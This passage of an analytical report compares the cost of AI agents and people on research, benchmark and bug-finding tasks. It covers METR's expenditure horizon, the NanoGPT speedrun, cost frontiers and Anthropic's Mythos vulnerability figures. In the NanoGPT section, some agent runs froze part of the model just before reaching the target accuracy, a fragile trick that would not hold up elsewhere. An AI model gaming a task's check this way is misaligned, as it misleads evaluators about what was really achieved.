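The two curves cross only if the agent's progress slows down sooner than people's does. Otherwise, an agent that beat people on a $1,000 budget could beat them on a $10,000 budget by running ten times. METR explains the slowdown by comparing research to picking apples. An agent quickly picks the low apples, leaving few within reach for a second run. People pick more slowly but can reach higher.

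Suppose it takes $2,500 of human work to make a program 1% faster, and an agent makes it 1.2% faster after spending $3,000 but then finds no further speedups.

| Agent's spending | Total speed-up | Human cost of the same speed-up | Saving from using the agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| $500 | 0.6% | $1,500 | $1,000 |
| $1,000 | 1.0% | $2,500 | $1,500 |
| $3,000 | 1.2% | $3,000 | $0 |
| $10,000 | 1.2% | $3,000 | −$7,000 |

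The agent's expenditure horizon is $3,000, because spending that much on either the agent or people buys a 1.2% speed-up. Spending more on the agent doesn't change the horizon. It would also be $3,000 if the agent had reached 1.2% after spending only $100 and then made no further progress, since people would still need $3,000 to match it. The horizon therefore depends mostly on how large a speed-up the agent reaches, and can be the same for agents that spend very different amounts to reach it.

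METR's note on measures of ability includes several others based on the same curves. One is the largest saving an agent offers compared with people. In the table, this is $1,500, at a budget of $1,000. An agent that reached 1.2% for $100 would save $2,900. The largest saving is closer to the agent's economic value, but METR finds the expenditure horizon easier to explain and estimate.

Evaluators can also measure the return to extra spending, such as the additional speed-up from each doubling of the budget. In the example, doubling from $500 to $1,000 adds 0.4 percentage points, and any doubling after $3,000 adds nothing. This measure is useful for agents that keep improving, because their score at any one budget depends on where the evaluator happened to stop.

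A third measure is the score net of cost, which requires putting a dollar value on the result. If a company would pay $4,000 for each 1% speed-up, it should stop the agent once it has spent $1,000. At that point the agent has achieved a 1% speed-up, for a net gain of $3,000, which is worth as much to the company as a free 0.75% speed-up. A company that would pay only $800 per 1% shouldn't run the agent at any of the budgets in the table.

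Some agents may eventually outperform people at every budget. The curves would then never cross, and there would be no expenditure horizon. Evaluators could still report the ratio of a person's cost to the agent's cost for the same score.

### The NanoGPT speedrun

METR tested the expenditure horizon on the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model to a fixed level of accuracy as fast as possible on eight GPUs. METR counts 77 records between May 2024 and March 2026, which cut the training time from 45 minutes to 1.43 minutes. Developers of much larger models have adopted Muon, a training method that first appeared in the contest's third record.

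Four of the records credit an AI agent together with a person. These records are weak evidence of what agents can do alone, because the public history doesn't show how much the people guided the agents, what the runs cost or how many attempts failed. So METR ran agents itself, with a known budget.

METR first estimated what people's progress costs. Two leading contributors recalled spending 142 hours on six records that together made training 9.8% faster, which is about 14 hours per 1%. METR also had Claude Opus 4.6 estimate the work behind every record from the changes to the code, which gave about 10 hours per 1%. The model's estimates for the six records were too low in total, so METR multiplied all its estimates by 1.58, raising the figure to about 16 hours per 1%. At an assumed wage of $150 an hour, that is $2,400 per 1%, which METR rounded to $2,500.

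Six models then tried to improve on record 78, which trains the model in about 86 seconds. Each could spend up to $10,000 on tokens and GPU time over five days. The agents had continuous access to 32 GPUs, and their experiments made up about 70 to 90% of the cost of most runs.

Some of the progress the agents recorded was noise. Training time varies a little from run to run, so an agent that tries many useless changes and keeps the fastest result will seem to make progress. GPT-5.5 produced about 650 variants. If the measured times vary randomly by 0.3%, the best of 650 useless changes will look about 0.9% faster. The agents averaged several runs to confirm promising changes, which reduces this error but doesn't remove it. When a solution seemed to improve the record, METR reran it at least 40 times.

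The apparent gains of GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 disappeared in these reruns, so both models had expenditure horizons of $0. The other four models had horizons of $600 to $3,300. GPT-5.5 made training about 1% faster and had a horizon of $2,300, while Claude Opus 4.8 made it about 1.5% faster and had a horizon of $3,300. METR estimates all human work on the speedrun at about $250,000, so the longest horizon is little more than 1% of that. METR concludes that agents working alone have had minimal effect on progress in the contest.

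Even the confirmed gains included changes that the contest would reject. Some runs froze part of the model just before it reached the target accuracy, which saves time in this contest but is too fragile to be useful elsewhere. The contest's maintainer would accept changes that account for roughly 60% of Opus 4.8's speed-up and 50% of GPT-5.5's. That leaves speed-ups of about 0.9% and 0.5%, which would cost people $2,250 and $1,250 to achieve. The maintainer described most of the agents' work as adjusting settings, but praised GPT-5.5 for a faster way of loading the training data.

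### How firm the NanoGPT figures are

The horizons depend heavily on the human cost of a 1% speed-up, so METR recalculated them with a lower and a higher cost.

| Human cost of a 1% speed-up | Claude Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|
| $1,000 | $120 | $160 |
| $2,500 | $3,300 | $2,300 |
| $10,000 | $14,400 | $9,400 |

When the human cost falls from $2,500 to $1,000, Opus 4.8's horizon becomes about 27 times shorter, and GPT-5.5 moves slightly ahead. The agents spend a good deal on experiments before they find much, so cheaper human work overtakes them almost immediately. A more economical scaffold could make a large difference. If Opus 4.8 had found its 1.5% for a few hundred dollars, its horizon would be about $1,500 even at the lowest human cost. The $14,400 figure is uncertain because no run cost more than $10,000, and the agents might have found more in a longer run.

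The choice of wage alone could produce differences this large. METR chose $150 an hour to match the salary of a junior AI researcher. At the $50 an hour that METR pays some baseliners, 16 hours would cost $800, which is less than the lowest cost in the table.

METR's estimate of the hours is more likely to be too low than too high. It leaves out about 500 hours that one of the two contributors reported spending over the year on thinking and talking about ideas. That adds about 28 hours to each of that person's 18 records, compared with an average of 24 hours for the six records covered in the interviews. The estimate also omits the time spent on research papers that inspired some records and the time of people who tried to set a record and failed, whereas the agents' bills include every failed experiment. Ten people account for 90% of the total speed-up, which METR finds somewhat reassuring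 because it makes a large hidden group of contributors less likely.

The human cost also leaves out GPUs, but this matters less because including them would raise the cost by less than 10%. The two contributors each spent $3,000 to $4,000 on GPUs across all their records, or roughly $300 per record. At $150 an hour, the labour for an average record cost about $3,600.

Agents might have done better starting from an earlier record, since people and other agents had already found many of the improvements by record 78. But when METR began some runs from record 12, Claude Opus 4.7 applied improvements it had memorized from later records. METR found no sign that the models had information about any record after 78, but it doesn't know whether their developers had trained them on the contest.

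All these results come from one problem, and the model in the speedrun is tiny compared with commercial ones. They also describe agents working alone, whereas researchers usually work with an agent and can step in when it gets stuck. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* noted at the time that the study did not include Claude Fable 5, GPT-5.6 Sol or Claude Opus 5, and developers have since released several stronger models. The low horizons are therefore weak evidence about today's agents, which could keep making progress on the same problem well beyond $3,300.

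## Benchmarks that report or limit cost per task

METR's NanoGPT study gave each agent up to $10,000 to work on one problem. Benchmarks with many tasks account for money in one of three ways. Some report what each run cost, so buyers can see the price of a given score. Others set a spending limit and measure how much an agent achieves within it. A third group uses jobs that people were paid to do and adds up the fees for the jobs an agent completes, to estimate how much paid work the agent could take over.

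### Plotting score against cost

ARC Prize, a nonprofit foundation, publishes costs alongside scores for its ARC-AGI tests, puzzles that people can solve without training. In the newest version, ARC-AGI-3, an agent plays unfamiliar turn-based games and has to work out the rules and goal for itself. In *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, ARC Prize gives results for two scaffolds and six levels of reasoning effort. The standard scaffold carries forward only the notes the model saves. The provider's scaffold uses OpenAI's own features to preserve the model's hidden reasoning between steps and condense long conversations.

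| Reasoning effort | Standard scaffold | Provider's scaffold |
|---|---|---|
| Max | 62.7% for $26,098 | 98.6% for $17,332 |
| Extra high | 59.3% for $37,317 | 98.4% for $18,147 |
| High | 54.8% for $40,705 | 99.9% for $18,817 |
| Medium | 38.6% for $48,090 | 98.4% for $19,285 |
| Low | 17.5% for $38,166 | 98.0% for $21,298 |
| None | 35.2% for $49,791 | 96.7% for $23,457 |

On a plot of score against cost, the efficient frontier (or Pareto frontier) consists of the runs whose scores no cheaper run equals or beats. Only two of these twelve runs are on it, one that scored 98.6% for $17,332 and one that scored 99.9% for $18,817. ARC Prize runs each test only once, so the 1.3-point difference in their scores may be due to chance.

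More reasoning made these runs cheaper, although it usually raises the cost. An agent that understands a game sooner probably needs fewer moves, and each move adds token costs.

Princeton University's *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (HAL) draws cost-accuracy frontiers for nine agent benchmarks. In the original analysis, Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues (2025) found that the most expensive model was on the frontier for only one benchmark. On average, a benchmark's frontier included fewer than a third of the models. On SciCode, a test of scientific programming, HAL lists both o3 with tools and o4-mini without tools at 9.2%, at costs of $111.11 and $1.74 respectively. HAL has stopped adding new models, so its results describe the agents of 2025.

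HAL joins the points on its frontier with straight lines, as *AI Agents That Matter* (2024) did, because a user can divide tasks between two agents. If one agent solves 40% of tasks at $1 per task and another solves 60% at $3, sending half the tasks to each solves 50% at an average of $2. An agent that solves 45% at $2 is therefore a poor choice, even though neither of the other two beats it on both cost and score.

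The testing company Artificial Analysis reports an average cost per task on its Intelligence Index, which combines several tests. On September 1, 2026, Claude Fable 5.1 scored 66 at its highest effort setting, for $3.76 per task, and 65 at the next setting down, for $2.72, so the last point raised the cost by 38% (Artificial Analysis, 2026). Eight days later, Artificial Analysis reported that GPT-6 Astra had tied with Fable 5.1 at about 40% of the cost, or roughly $1.50 per task. In a later version of the index, it found that OpenAI's models made up most of the frontier and models from three other companies made up the rest. In November, it reported that Google's Gemini 4 Neon scored slightly higher than Gemini 4 Carbon and cost about 17% less per task.

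These plots make small differences look more certain than they are. In *Beyond Leaderboard Ranks*, Srinivasan and Menzies (2026) compared each agent on HAL's frontiers with the next more expensive one, across seven benchmarks. In 27 of 35 comparisons, the results were not enough to establish that the more expensive agent was more accurate.

The test uses only the tasks that one agent solved and the other didn't, and calculates how often coin tosses would produce a split at least as uneven. If there are five such tasks, all five would favour the same agent by chance 6% of the time. With six, this falls to 3%. On a 48-task benchmark, a gap of fewer than six tasks (12.5 percentage points) therefore can't be statistically significant at the usual 5% level.

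On 48 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, the best run cost $170.78. A run by another agent cost $34.16 and solved seven fewer tasks, a gap of 14.6 percentage points. That gap was too small to show which agent was better, because each solved some tasks that the other missed. Srinivasan and Menzies caution that this doesn't make the two agents equally good. A buyer should test the cheaper one on more tasks before paying five times as much for the other.

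### Cost per attempt and cost per success

The cost per attempt is the total cost of a run divided by the number of tasks. The cost per success is the total cost divided by the number of tasks solved, which is the same measure as the cost-of-pass METR describes. HAL's page on *Claude Code* lists results for four models using that scaffold on the 45 tasks of CORE-Bench Hard, another version of the test on rerunning published research. The last column adds the earlier estimate of $9 for a person to check each attempt.

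| Model | Tasks solved | Cost per attempt | Cost per success | Cost per success with checking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 21 | $1.46 | $3.12 | $22.41 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 28 | $1.52 | $2.44 | $16.90 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 35 | $1.94 | $2.49 | $14.06 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 19 | $7.37 | $17.46 | $38.78 |

Sonnet 4 costs less per attempt than Opus 4.5 but more per success, because it fails more often. Sonnet 4.5 has the lowest cost per success, but not once the cost of paying someone to check the results is included. Checking a failed attempt costs as much as checking a successful one, so checking adds more to the cost per success of less accurate models.

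Scoring errors also affect the cost per success. When HAL's staff regraded Opus 4.5 by hand, its accuracy rose from 77.8% to 95.5% (43 tasks solved), and its cost per success without checking fell to $2.03. HAL then declared the benchmark solved.

An average can hide how expensive the hardest tasks are. Srinivasan and Menzies found that an attempt cost an average of $4.38 on SWE-bench tasks that agents solved less than 30% of the time, compared with $2.59 on tasks of medium difficulty. If an agent solved 15% of the hard tasks and half of the medium ones, each success would cost about $29 on the hard tasks and $5 on the medium ones. An evaluator who ran only the medium tasks to save money would underestimate the cost of the full benchmark by about 20%.

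### What happens at a spending limit

An earlier version of ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard* lists a limit of $50 of computing for 120 tasks, or about 42 cents per task, for entries to its public contest. ARC Prize limits commercial models to $10,000 per run. Neither limit covers the cost of training a model, which can be far higher.

The contest limit can change which system comes first. The winner of the 2025 contest solved 24% of the tasks in ARC-AGI-2, the previous version of the test, at 20 cents per task, according to *ARC Prize 2025* (2026). The best commercial model at the time, Claude Opus 4.5, scored 37.6% at $2.20 per task, as ARC Prize reported. At that rate, 120 tasks would have cost $264, more than five times the contest limit. The winner was therefore the better system at 42 cents per task, and Opus 4.5 was better for anyone who could pay $2.20. (The two results come from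 different sets of hidden tasks, so the exact gap is uncertain.)

An agent that reaches the spending limit for a whole run leaves some tasks unfinished, and the evaluator has to decide how to score them. ARC Prize marks them as wrong. Suppose a benchmark with 100 tasks and a $10,000 limit does the same. One agent spends $150 per task and solves 90% of those it attempts, so it runs out of money after 66 tasks and scores about 60%. Another spends $90 per task, attempts every task and scores 65%. With a $20,000 limit, the first agent would score 90% and the second would still score 65%.

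Under a per-task limit, money saved on easy tasks can't be spent on hard ones. AISI and Lyptus Research both used per-task token limits in their cybersecurity tests.

ARC Prize states on its *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard* that it shows only systems that cost less than $10,000 to run, but it published all twelve GPT-6 Astra runs, which each cost more. A strict limit is useful for comparing efficiency, but stopping these runs at $10,000 would have hidden that a model could nearly solve the test.

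Under a fixed dollar limit, an agent can do more work after a price cut. When OpenAI reduced the price of o3 from $40 to $8 per million output tokens, $1 bought 125,000 output tokens instead of 25,000. An agent that had kept reaching the limit might then finish its tasks and rise in the ranking, with no change to the model.

Artificial Analysis estimates that Anthropic's cut in the price of cached text, from $1 to 25 cents per million tokens, reduced the cost of Fable 5.1 from about $5.16 per task to $3.76. On a benchmark with a limit of $4 per task, the cut would have brought the model's average cost under the limit.

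Token limits don't change with prices, but they don't account for price differences between models. In 2025, a million output tokens cost $75 from Claude Opus 4.1 and 40 cents from Gemini 2.0 Flash. Kapoor and colleagues found that Opus 4.1 was on the efficient frontier for three of eight benchmarks when they plotted score against tokens, but for only one when they used dollars. If evaluators publish token counts as well as prices, readers can recalculate the results for any budget.

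Testing agents to choose one also costs money. In Srinivasan and Menzies's data, running all 34 agent configurations on the 48 SWE-bench tasks cost about $5,400. They simulated a cheaper method, successive halving, which tries every agent on a few tasks, drops the worse half and spends the remaining money testing the rest. About 80% of the time, with $354, this method chose an affordable agent that was indistinguishable from the best affordable one on the full data. The simulation assumed that evaluators know each task's cost before running it, which they usually don't. The method did less well without that knowledge.

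### Tasks priced by what people were paid

SWE-Lancer, which OpenAI released in February 2025, contains more than 1,400 freelance software jobs from the website Upwork, for which clients paid $1 million in total. The jobs range from $50 bug fixes to a $32,000 feature. In some, the model writes code, and automated tests check the result by imitating a user. In the rest, the model acts as a manager choosing between freelancers' proposals, and succeeds if it picks the same one as the real manager.

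A model earns the full price of each job it gets right. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the best model in the original study, earned about $400,000 of the $1 million. Management jobs account for more than half of the $1 million, and in these a model can earn the price of a feature by picking the right proposal, without writing any code. In February 2026, OpenAI reported that GPT-5.3-Codex succeeded on 81.4% of the coding jobs in the public part of the benchmark.

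BountyBench, from researchers at Stanford University and elsewhere, uses bug bounties, the rewards that organisations pay to people who report security flaws. It has 40 bounties, worth between $10 and $30,485 each, from 25 real software systems. Agents can try to detect a flaw, exploit one they have been told about, or repair it. In the 2025 study, the best agents repaired 90% of the flaws but detected only 12.5%.

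An agent with a high success rate can still earn little money when a few tasks are worth much more than the others. One agent succeeded on 90% of repair tasks, but those repairs were worth $14,422, less than half of the largest single bounty. An evaluator should therefore report both the number of successes and the total fees.

The Remote Labor Index, which Mazeika and colleagues introduced in October 2025, covers a wider range of work. It contains 240 projects that freelancers had completed for pay, in fields such as architecture, video production, game development and data analysis. An agent receives the client's instructions and files. People then judge whether a reasonable client would accept its work as at least as good as the freelancer's. The projects took the freelancers nearly 29 hours and cost about $630 on average, although half cost $200 or less.

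The best agent in October 2025 succeeded on 2.5% of the projects. In November 2026, Anthropic reported 41.3% for Claude Fable 5.2 at high effort, and about 21% for both Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra. The increase is strong evidence that AI has become better at completing whole projects, because the projects come from real clients and people judge the results. The index includes only projects that one freelancer could finish and hand over as files, so the top score doesn't mean that AI could do 41% of all remote work.

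These benchmarks report the fees an agent earns without subtracting the cost of the work. Suppose an agent attempts 100 projects worth $600 each. It uses $50 of tokens per project, and a person paid $60 an hour spends an hour checking each result, so the total cost is $11,000. An agent that succeeds on 41% of the projects earns $24,600 in fees, for a profit of $13,600. At 21%, the profit is $1,600, and at 2.5% the agent loses $9,500.

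Even this calculation favors the agent. A freelancer's fee also covers finding clients, discussing what they want and making revisions. Clients who receive unusable work may not come back. The fees were also set in a market where people did the work. If agents could do the same jobs for $50, competition would probably push the fees down.

### Falling prices and rising bills

The price of a given benchmark score has fallen quickly, as Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2026), in *The Price of Progress*, show in a study first released in November 2025. They took the number of tokens that each model used on three benchmarks from Epoch AI's records and multiplied it by the lowest token prices available at the time. Those prices came from archived Artificial Analysis pages from April 2024 to November 2025. They then fitted this formula:

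log(price) = β0 + β1 · log-odds(score) + β2 · time

The price is the cost of running the whole benchmark. β2 is the yearly change in the logarithm of the price for models with the same score. For example, a β2 of −1.67 means the price falls by a factor of e^1.67, or about 5.3, each year. The table gives results for models that were on the efficient frontier when Gundlach and colleagues recorded their prices.

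| Benchmark | Yearly fall in price | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|
| GPQA-Diamond (science questions) | 5.3 times | 2.4 to 11.5 |
| AIME (mathematics contest problems) | 11.7 times | 5.3 to 25.9 |
| SWE-bench Verified (software repairs) | 4.7 times | 0.7 to 32.2 |

Gundlach and colleagues summarise this as a five- to tenfold fall in price per year. The evidence is good for science and mathematics questions but much weaker for agents. The figure for SWE-bench Verified comes from only 13 data points, and its interval extends below 1, which does not rule out a price increase.

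Over the same period, the cost of running the best available model on these benchmarks rose three- to 18-fold per year. This cost can rise even as the price of reaching a fixed score falls, because the best model at any given time usually reasons for longer or is larger than earlier models. In an example from the paper, if the price of inference falls tenfold but the next small improvement needs 100 times as much inference, the cost of running the best model rises tenfold.

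The Decoder reported that Claude Fable 5, released in June 2026, scored 5.7% higher than Opus 4.8 on the Artificial Analysis index but cost twice as much to run, at $9,940 for the full index. OpenAI's o3 is an extreme example of high cost per task. In December 2024, it cost about $3,000 per task at its highest setting on the first version of ARC-AGI, so ARC Prize's $10,000 limit would have covered three tasks.

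The benchmarks in this study stayed the same, so the rising costs can't be due to longer tasks. This supports part of Ord's argument, that some of the leading models' progress comes from higher spending. On GPQA-Diamond, the scores of models on the efficient frontier rose about half as fast when Gundlach and colleagues held the price constant. In one year, a score of 50% would rise to about 79% at the full rate and about 66% at the slower one. Rising costs explained much less of the progress on SWE-bench Verified and AIME.

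A company that needs a fixed level of quality can expect its costs to fall, while one that always wants the best model may pay more each year. A new competitor can also suddenly lower the price of the best score. GPT-6 Astra matched Fable 5.1's score for less than half the money, even though OpenAI charged 2.5 times as much per token for Astra as for GPT-5.6 Sol.

### Why published costs are hard to compare

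Costs published at different times may use different price lists. HAL recorded 16 runs of o3 at the prices before a price cut, which makes them look five times as expensive as they would at the new prices. Srinivasan and Menzies recalculated the cost of HAL's runs from the runs' token records, using one set of prices. Most of the published costs were about right, but the worst was 11.7 times too high, at $489.29 instead of $41.76.

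That error apparently came from counting cached text twice. A correct calculation charges four kinds of tokens at four prices:

cost = new input × input price + cache reads × read price + cache writes × write price + output × output price

GPT-6 Astra costs $10 per million tokens of new input, $1 for text read from the cache, $12.50 for text written to it and $50 for output. Suppose an agent uses 9 million input tokens read from the cache, 500,000 written to it and 500,000 new ones, and produces 100,000 tokens of output. The run costs $25.25. It would cost $105 if all 10 million input tokens were charged at the price for new input.

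Agents read a lot of cached text. Anthropic's price cut saved $1.40 per task, which implies that Fable 5.1 read about 1.9 million cached tokens in an average task. Artificial Analysis began including cached tokens in its cost figures only in June 2026, so its earlier figures aren't directly comparable with later ones.

Subsidies can make a model look cheaper to run than it is. Gundlach and colleagues excluded models with a listed price of zero, which they think were mostly promotional offers. ARC Prize uses public retail prices, which anyone can check. But a retail price includes whatever profit or loss the provider makes on each token, so a low price doesn't prove that a model is efficient.

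Evaluators also differ in how many attempts they pay for. Epoch AI runs many models 8 to 16 times on the same benchmark, so Gundlach and colleagues divided its token counts by the number of runs. Otherwise, a model run 16 times would have looked 16 times as expensive as if it had been run once. The cost of a best-of-k score, by contrast, should include all k attempts.

The scaffold can matter more than any of these. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI Community Leaderboard* lists results that developers reported for their own agents on the public games of ARC-AGI-3. One agent scored 99.0% for $400, while another, entered ten weeks earlier, scored 38.1% for $18,000. Some of the difference may come from better models or from tuning on the public games.

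Human cost can also be defined in different ways. ARC Prize paid its human testers $115 per session plus $5 for each game they completed, or about $12.78 per attempted game before the bonuses. It also calculates that the energy their brains used would cost less than a tenth of a cent per game if bought as electricity. The amount paid to testers is the better comparison for an employer, who has to pay people for their time. Comparing a model's retail price with the cost of a brain's energy would exaggerate the model's relative cost, since the retail price also covers the provider's hardware and staff.

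## Why company figures for the cost of finding a bug are hard to check

AI companies publish what it costs to find security flaws in real software with their agents. Outsiders can check these figures less easily than a benchmark's cost per task, where they know the number of tasks and can usually look up the prices. This is because nobody knows beforehand how many flaws a program contains, and most flaws stay secret until someone repairs them. The best-known example of a company publishing such figures is Anthropic's April 2026 account of how Claude Mythos Preview searched OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security.

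### One search, several prices

In *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities*, Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026) put a program and its source code on an isolated system and ask an agent to find a security flaw. Each agent concentrates on a different file, so that hundreds of them don't report the same flaw. The researchers start with the files that the model rates most likely to contain flaws. Another copy of the model then reads the reports and filters out flaws that are real but trivial.

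About 1,000 runs on OpenBSD cost under $20,000 in total and turned up a 27-year-old flaw and "several dozen more findings". The run that found the old flaw cost under $50, but Carlini and colleagues say this figure makes sense only in hindsight, because nobody knows in advance which run will succeed.

A buyer who wanted that flaw would have had to pay for the other 999 runs too, and might still not have found it. If each run has a 1 in 1,000 chance of finding the flaw, 37% of 1,000-run searches will miss it.

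The same search therefore has several possible prices, depending on which figures the reader uses to calculate them. Because "several dozen" is not an exact number, the table uses an assumed count of 36 findings.

| What the price covers | Calculation | Price |
|---|---|---|
| The successful run | As reported | Under $50 |
| The 27-year-old flaw | The whole search | Under $20,000 |
| One finding | $20,000 / 36 | About $555 |
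| One confirmed bug (illustration) | ($20,000 + $21,600) / 18 | About $2,300 |

The last row is the cost per confirmed bug, which is all spending on the search divided by the number of flaws that turn out to be real and new. Its assumptions are that a person earning $150 an hour spends four hours checking each finding, and that half of the findings are confirmed. Checking then costs $21,600, slightly more than the search itself.

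With other assumptions, the same $20,000 search gives very different results.

| Share of findings that are real and new | One hour of checking each | Four hours of checking each |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | $780 | $1,280 |
| 50% | $1,410 | $2,310 |
| 20% | $3,530 | $5,780 |

The top row may be closer to the truth for the flaws Anthropic mostly looked for, which are errors in how a program handles memory. A standard tool can confirm these errors automatically. Carlini and colleagues had found no false alarms of this kind in FFmpeg, a widely used video program that cost them about $10,000 to search. All 112 bugs that an earlier model reported in the Firefox browser were real. But the tool doesn't show whether somebody has already reported a bug, or whether the bug matters.

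### What the bill leaves out

Carlini and colleagues give the cost of two searches. Anthropic had scanned more than 1,000 open-source projects by late May, according to *Project Glasswing* (2026), its update on the programme that gave about 50 organisations early access to the model. Readers can't tell how many of those scans found nothing useful. If five $20,000 searches had found nothing useful for each one that found a flaw like OpenBSD's, finding such a flaw would have cost $120,000, including the failed searches.

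The $20,000 also appears to leave out staff costs. A small team of researchers worked on these searches for several weeks, and Anthropic hired contractors to check the reports. If four people spent a month on the project at $150 an hour, and a tenth of that time went to OpenBSD, their work would add $9,600, or about $270 per finding. The cost of developing the model matters less to a customer, who pays for it only through the price of tokens. But Anthropic gives no token counts with the $20,000 figure, so readers can't recalculate it after a price change.

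Leaving out staff time can make the cost of finding a bug look far too low. Semgrep's *Mythos* mentions two researchers who found more than 100 bugs in operating-system kernels in 30 days, at $4 per bug. If the $4 covers only the model, and both researchers worked full time for 20 of those days, their labour at $150 an hour would add as much as $480 per bug.

Luck also affects the cost per finding. The security company Tenable tested the model for more than 500 hours and reports in *AI code security with Claude Mythos Preview* that the number of findings varied by up to 30% from run to run. A 30% change would turn 36 findings into 25 or 47, and $555 per finding into about $800 or $430.

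The cost of finding a bug in one program may not hold for another, so a figure for OpenBSD may not help a hospital supplier set a budget. In *Mythos and Cybersecurity*, published on Schneier on Security, the security expert Bruce Schneier and David Lie argue that language models do best on software like the code they were trained on, which includes popular open-source projects. They expect models to do worse, without expert help, on software such as medical device firmware or regional banking systems.

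### How many of the findings are real

In April, Schneier and Lie complained mainly that nobody outside Anthropic knew how often the model raised false alarms before any filtering. Anthropic had reported that contractors gave exactly the same severity rating as the model for 89% of 198 flaws. That figure covers only the reports that reached a reviewer, so it doesn't measure how many bad reports the model produced before filtering.

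Anthropic (2026) has since published much more on a public dashboard, which covers findings by all its models in open-source software.

| Stage, as of November 2, 2026 | Findings |
|---|---|
| Candidates produced by the models | 37,966 |
| Reviewed by outside security firms | 6,376 |
| Confirmed by those firms | 6,009 |
| Reported to the software's maintainers | 5,087 |
| Repaired | 629 |

The firms confirmed 94.2% of what they reviewed, which is strong evidence that the models find real flaws in large numbers, but we can infer little from it about the 31,590 candidates the firms haven't reviewed. The overall rate would be 16% if none of those were real and 99% if all of them were. The true rate is probably well inside that range, but the reviewed findings can't narrow the range because Anthropic prioritizes the ones it considers most serious.

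Of the 5,087 reports that maintainers received, Anthropic sent 3,225 directly, without the firms' independent check, in some cases because maintainers asked for them.

In September, Help Net Security's *Most of the bugs Claude Mythos found have never been checked* (2026) reported that nobody outside Anthropic had reviewed 21,119 of 23,019 candidates. The headline slightly overstates the evidence, since Anthropic's own staff had checked some of those candidates, and the counts were from May. Since May, the share reviewed by outside firms has doubled from 8% to 17%, but the number still awaiting outside review has grown by about 10,000.

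"Confirmed" also has a looser meaning on the dashboard than in the cost per confirmed bug. Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) explains that the 94.2% includes duplicates and bugs that the maintainers won't fix. In November, Anthropic lowered three of its totals, mainly because many reported findings turned out to duplicate its other findings.

The cost per bug depends heavily on the stage at which bugs are counted. If every candidate had cost $555, the whole programme would have cost about $21 million, or roughly $33,500 for each flaw repaired so far. That figure is too high to treat as final, because repairs take time and maintainers are overloaded. Anthropic considers the number of repairs a slower but more reliable measure of impact than the number of confirmed findings.

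Some outsiders suspect that the low number of repairs is a sign of weak findings. Schneier (2026), in *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, called the data fishy and objected to Anthropic's refusal to release details. Garrity (2026), in *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, counted 245 findings on Anthropic's public list that Anthropic had withdrawn and 202 that had been repaired. Garrity, whose employer VulnCheck sells data on software flaws, took this as a reason to doubt the confirmation rate.

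A withdrawn finding isn't necessarily false, because Anthropic also marks an entry as withdrawn when it edits the details and lists the finding again. Garrity's other discoveries are stronger evidence. Maintainers had repaired 18 of the flaws before Anthropic reported them, so those findings were real but no longer useful. Garrity also found that the list showed 202 repairs when the dashboard showed 421.

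### How serious the findings are

The model's severity ratings have looked worse as more people have reviewed them. After the 89% agreement in April, Anthropic reported in May that reviewers had assessed 1,752 findings that the model rated high or critical. They confirmed that 90.6% were real, but only 62.4% were both real and high or critical. Garrity then looked at flaws that both the model and the maintainers had rated, and found that the model rated 91.5% of them high or critical, while the maintainers gave those ratings to 51.3%.

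Maintainers know how people use their software. Help Net Security describes two cases in which an attacker would already have needed privileged access, which is difficult to work out from source code alone. At $2,300 per confirmed bug, each serious bug would cost about $4,600 if maintainers considered half of the confirmed bugs serious. A company that reports a cost per "critical" flaw therefore also needs to report who decided which flaws were critical.

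### The curl case

Daniel Stenberg leads the development of curl, a data-transfer program that runs on billions of devices. In *Mythos finds a curl vulnerability* (2026), he describes a scan of curl's 176,000 lines of code in May. Anthropic's programme had offered him access to the model, Mythos, but he never received it. Somebody else ran the scan and sent him the report.

The report listed five "confirmed" security flaws. After several hours of work, curl's security team found that only one was a security flaw, and its severity was low. Three of the others were false alarms, and the other was an ordinary bug with no effect on security. Stenberg concluded that the excitement about the model was mainly marketing.

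Only one of the five findings in curl was a real flaw, far below the 94.2% on Anthropic's dashboard, and chance is unlikely to explain the difference. If 90% of findings were real everywhere, a scan with five findings would turn up one real flaw or none only about once in 2,000 times. Either curl is an unusually difficult target, or its team applies a stricter standard than the outside firms.

Curl is a difficult target because other AI tools had already led to between 200 and 300 fixes in the previous eight to ten months, including probably a dozen or more for security flaws. Whoever searches first finds the easy bugs, and the remaining ones cost more to find. The cost per bug therefore depends partly on how well others have already searched the code.

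The results for curl and Firefox can't confirm or refute the cost Anthropic gave for OpenBSD, because neither comes with a cost. In the comments on *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overstated*, Stanislav Fort of the security company AISLE points out that its system found six more flaws in curl after the Mythos scan. The essay itself puts more weight on Firefox, where Mozilla repaired 271 flaws that it found with Mythos. This is good evidence of the model's ability, because Mozilla judged the flaws itself and had to repair them.

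Stenberg, for all his doubts about this model, considers AI tools much better at finding flaws than the older kind of code analyser.

### AISLE's test with small models

Anthropic's $20,000 would be a poor guide to what such a search has to cost if a much cheaper model could have found the same flaws. Fort tested this in April in *AI Cybersecurity After Mythos* by giving small models the pieces of code that contained flaws from Anthropic's announcement. All eight, including one that costs 11 cents per million tokens, recognised a flaw in the operating system FreeBSD, but only one fully explained the OpenBSD flaw.

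Critics usually object that Fort showed the models where to look, when most of the work in a real search is finding the right few lines among millions. The OpenBSD prompt also included hints about what to consider. Fort acknowledges both points and calls the results an upper bound on what the models could do in a fully autonomous scan, but he replies that a good scaffold would narrow the search in much the same way.

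In *Needles and haystacks* (2026), Semgrep, which sells code-scanning tools, took away most of the help and gave five larger models eight attempts each to find the two flaws in the whole file. None fully identified either flaw, so finding them was probably not easy for the models of the time. But eight attempts are few compared with a thousand runs. A model with a 10% chance per attempt would fail all eight 43% of the time, and could still be the cheaper choice if each attempt cost very little.

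False alarms are the bigger problem for cheap models. When Fort gave seven of them the repaired FreeBSD code, only one correctly classified it as safe in all three trials, and three wrongly flagged a flaw every time.

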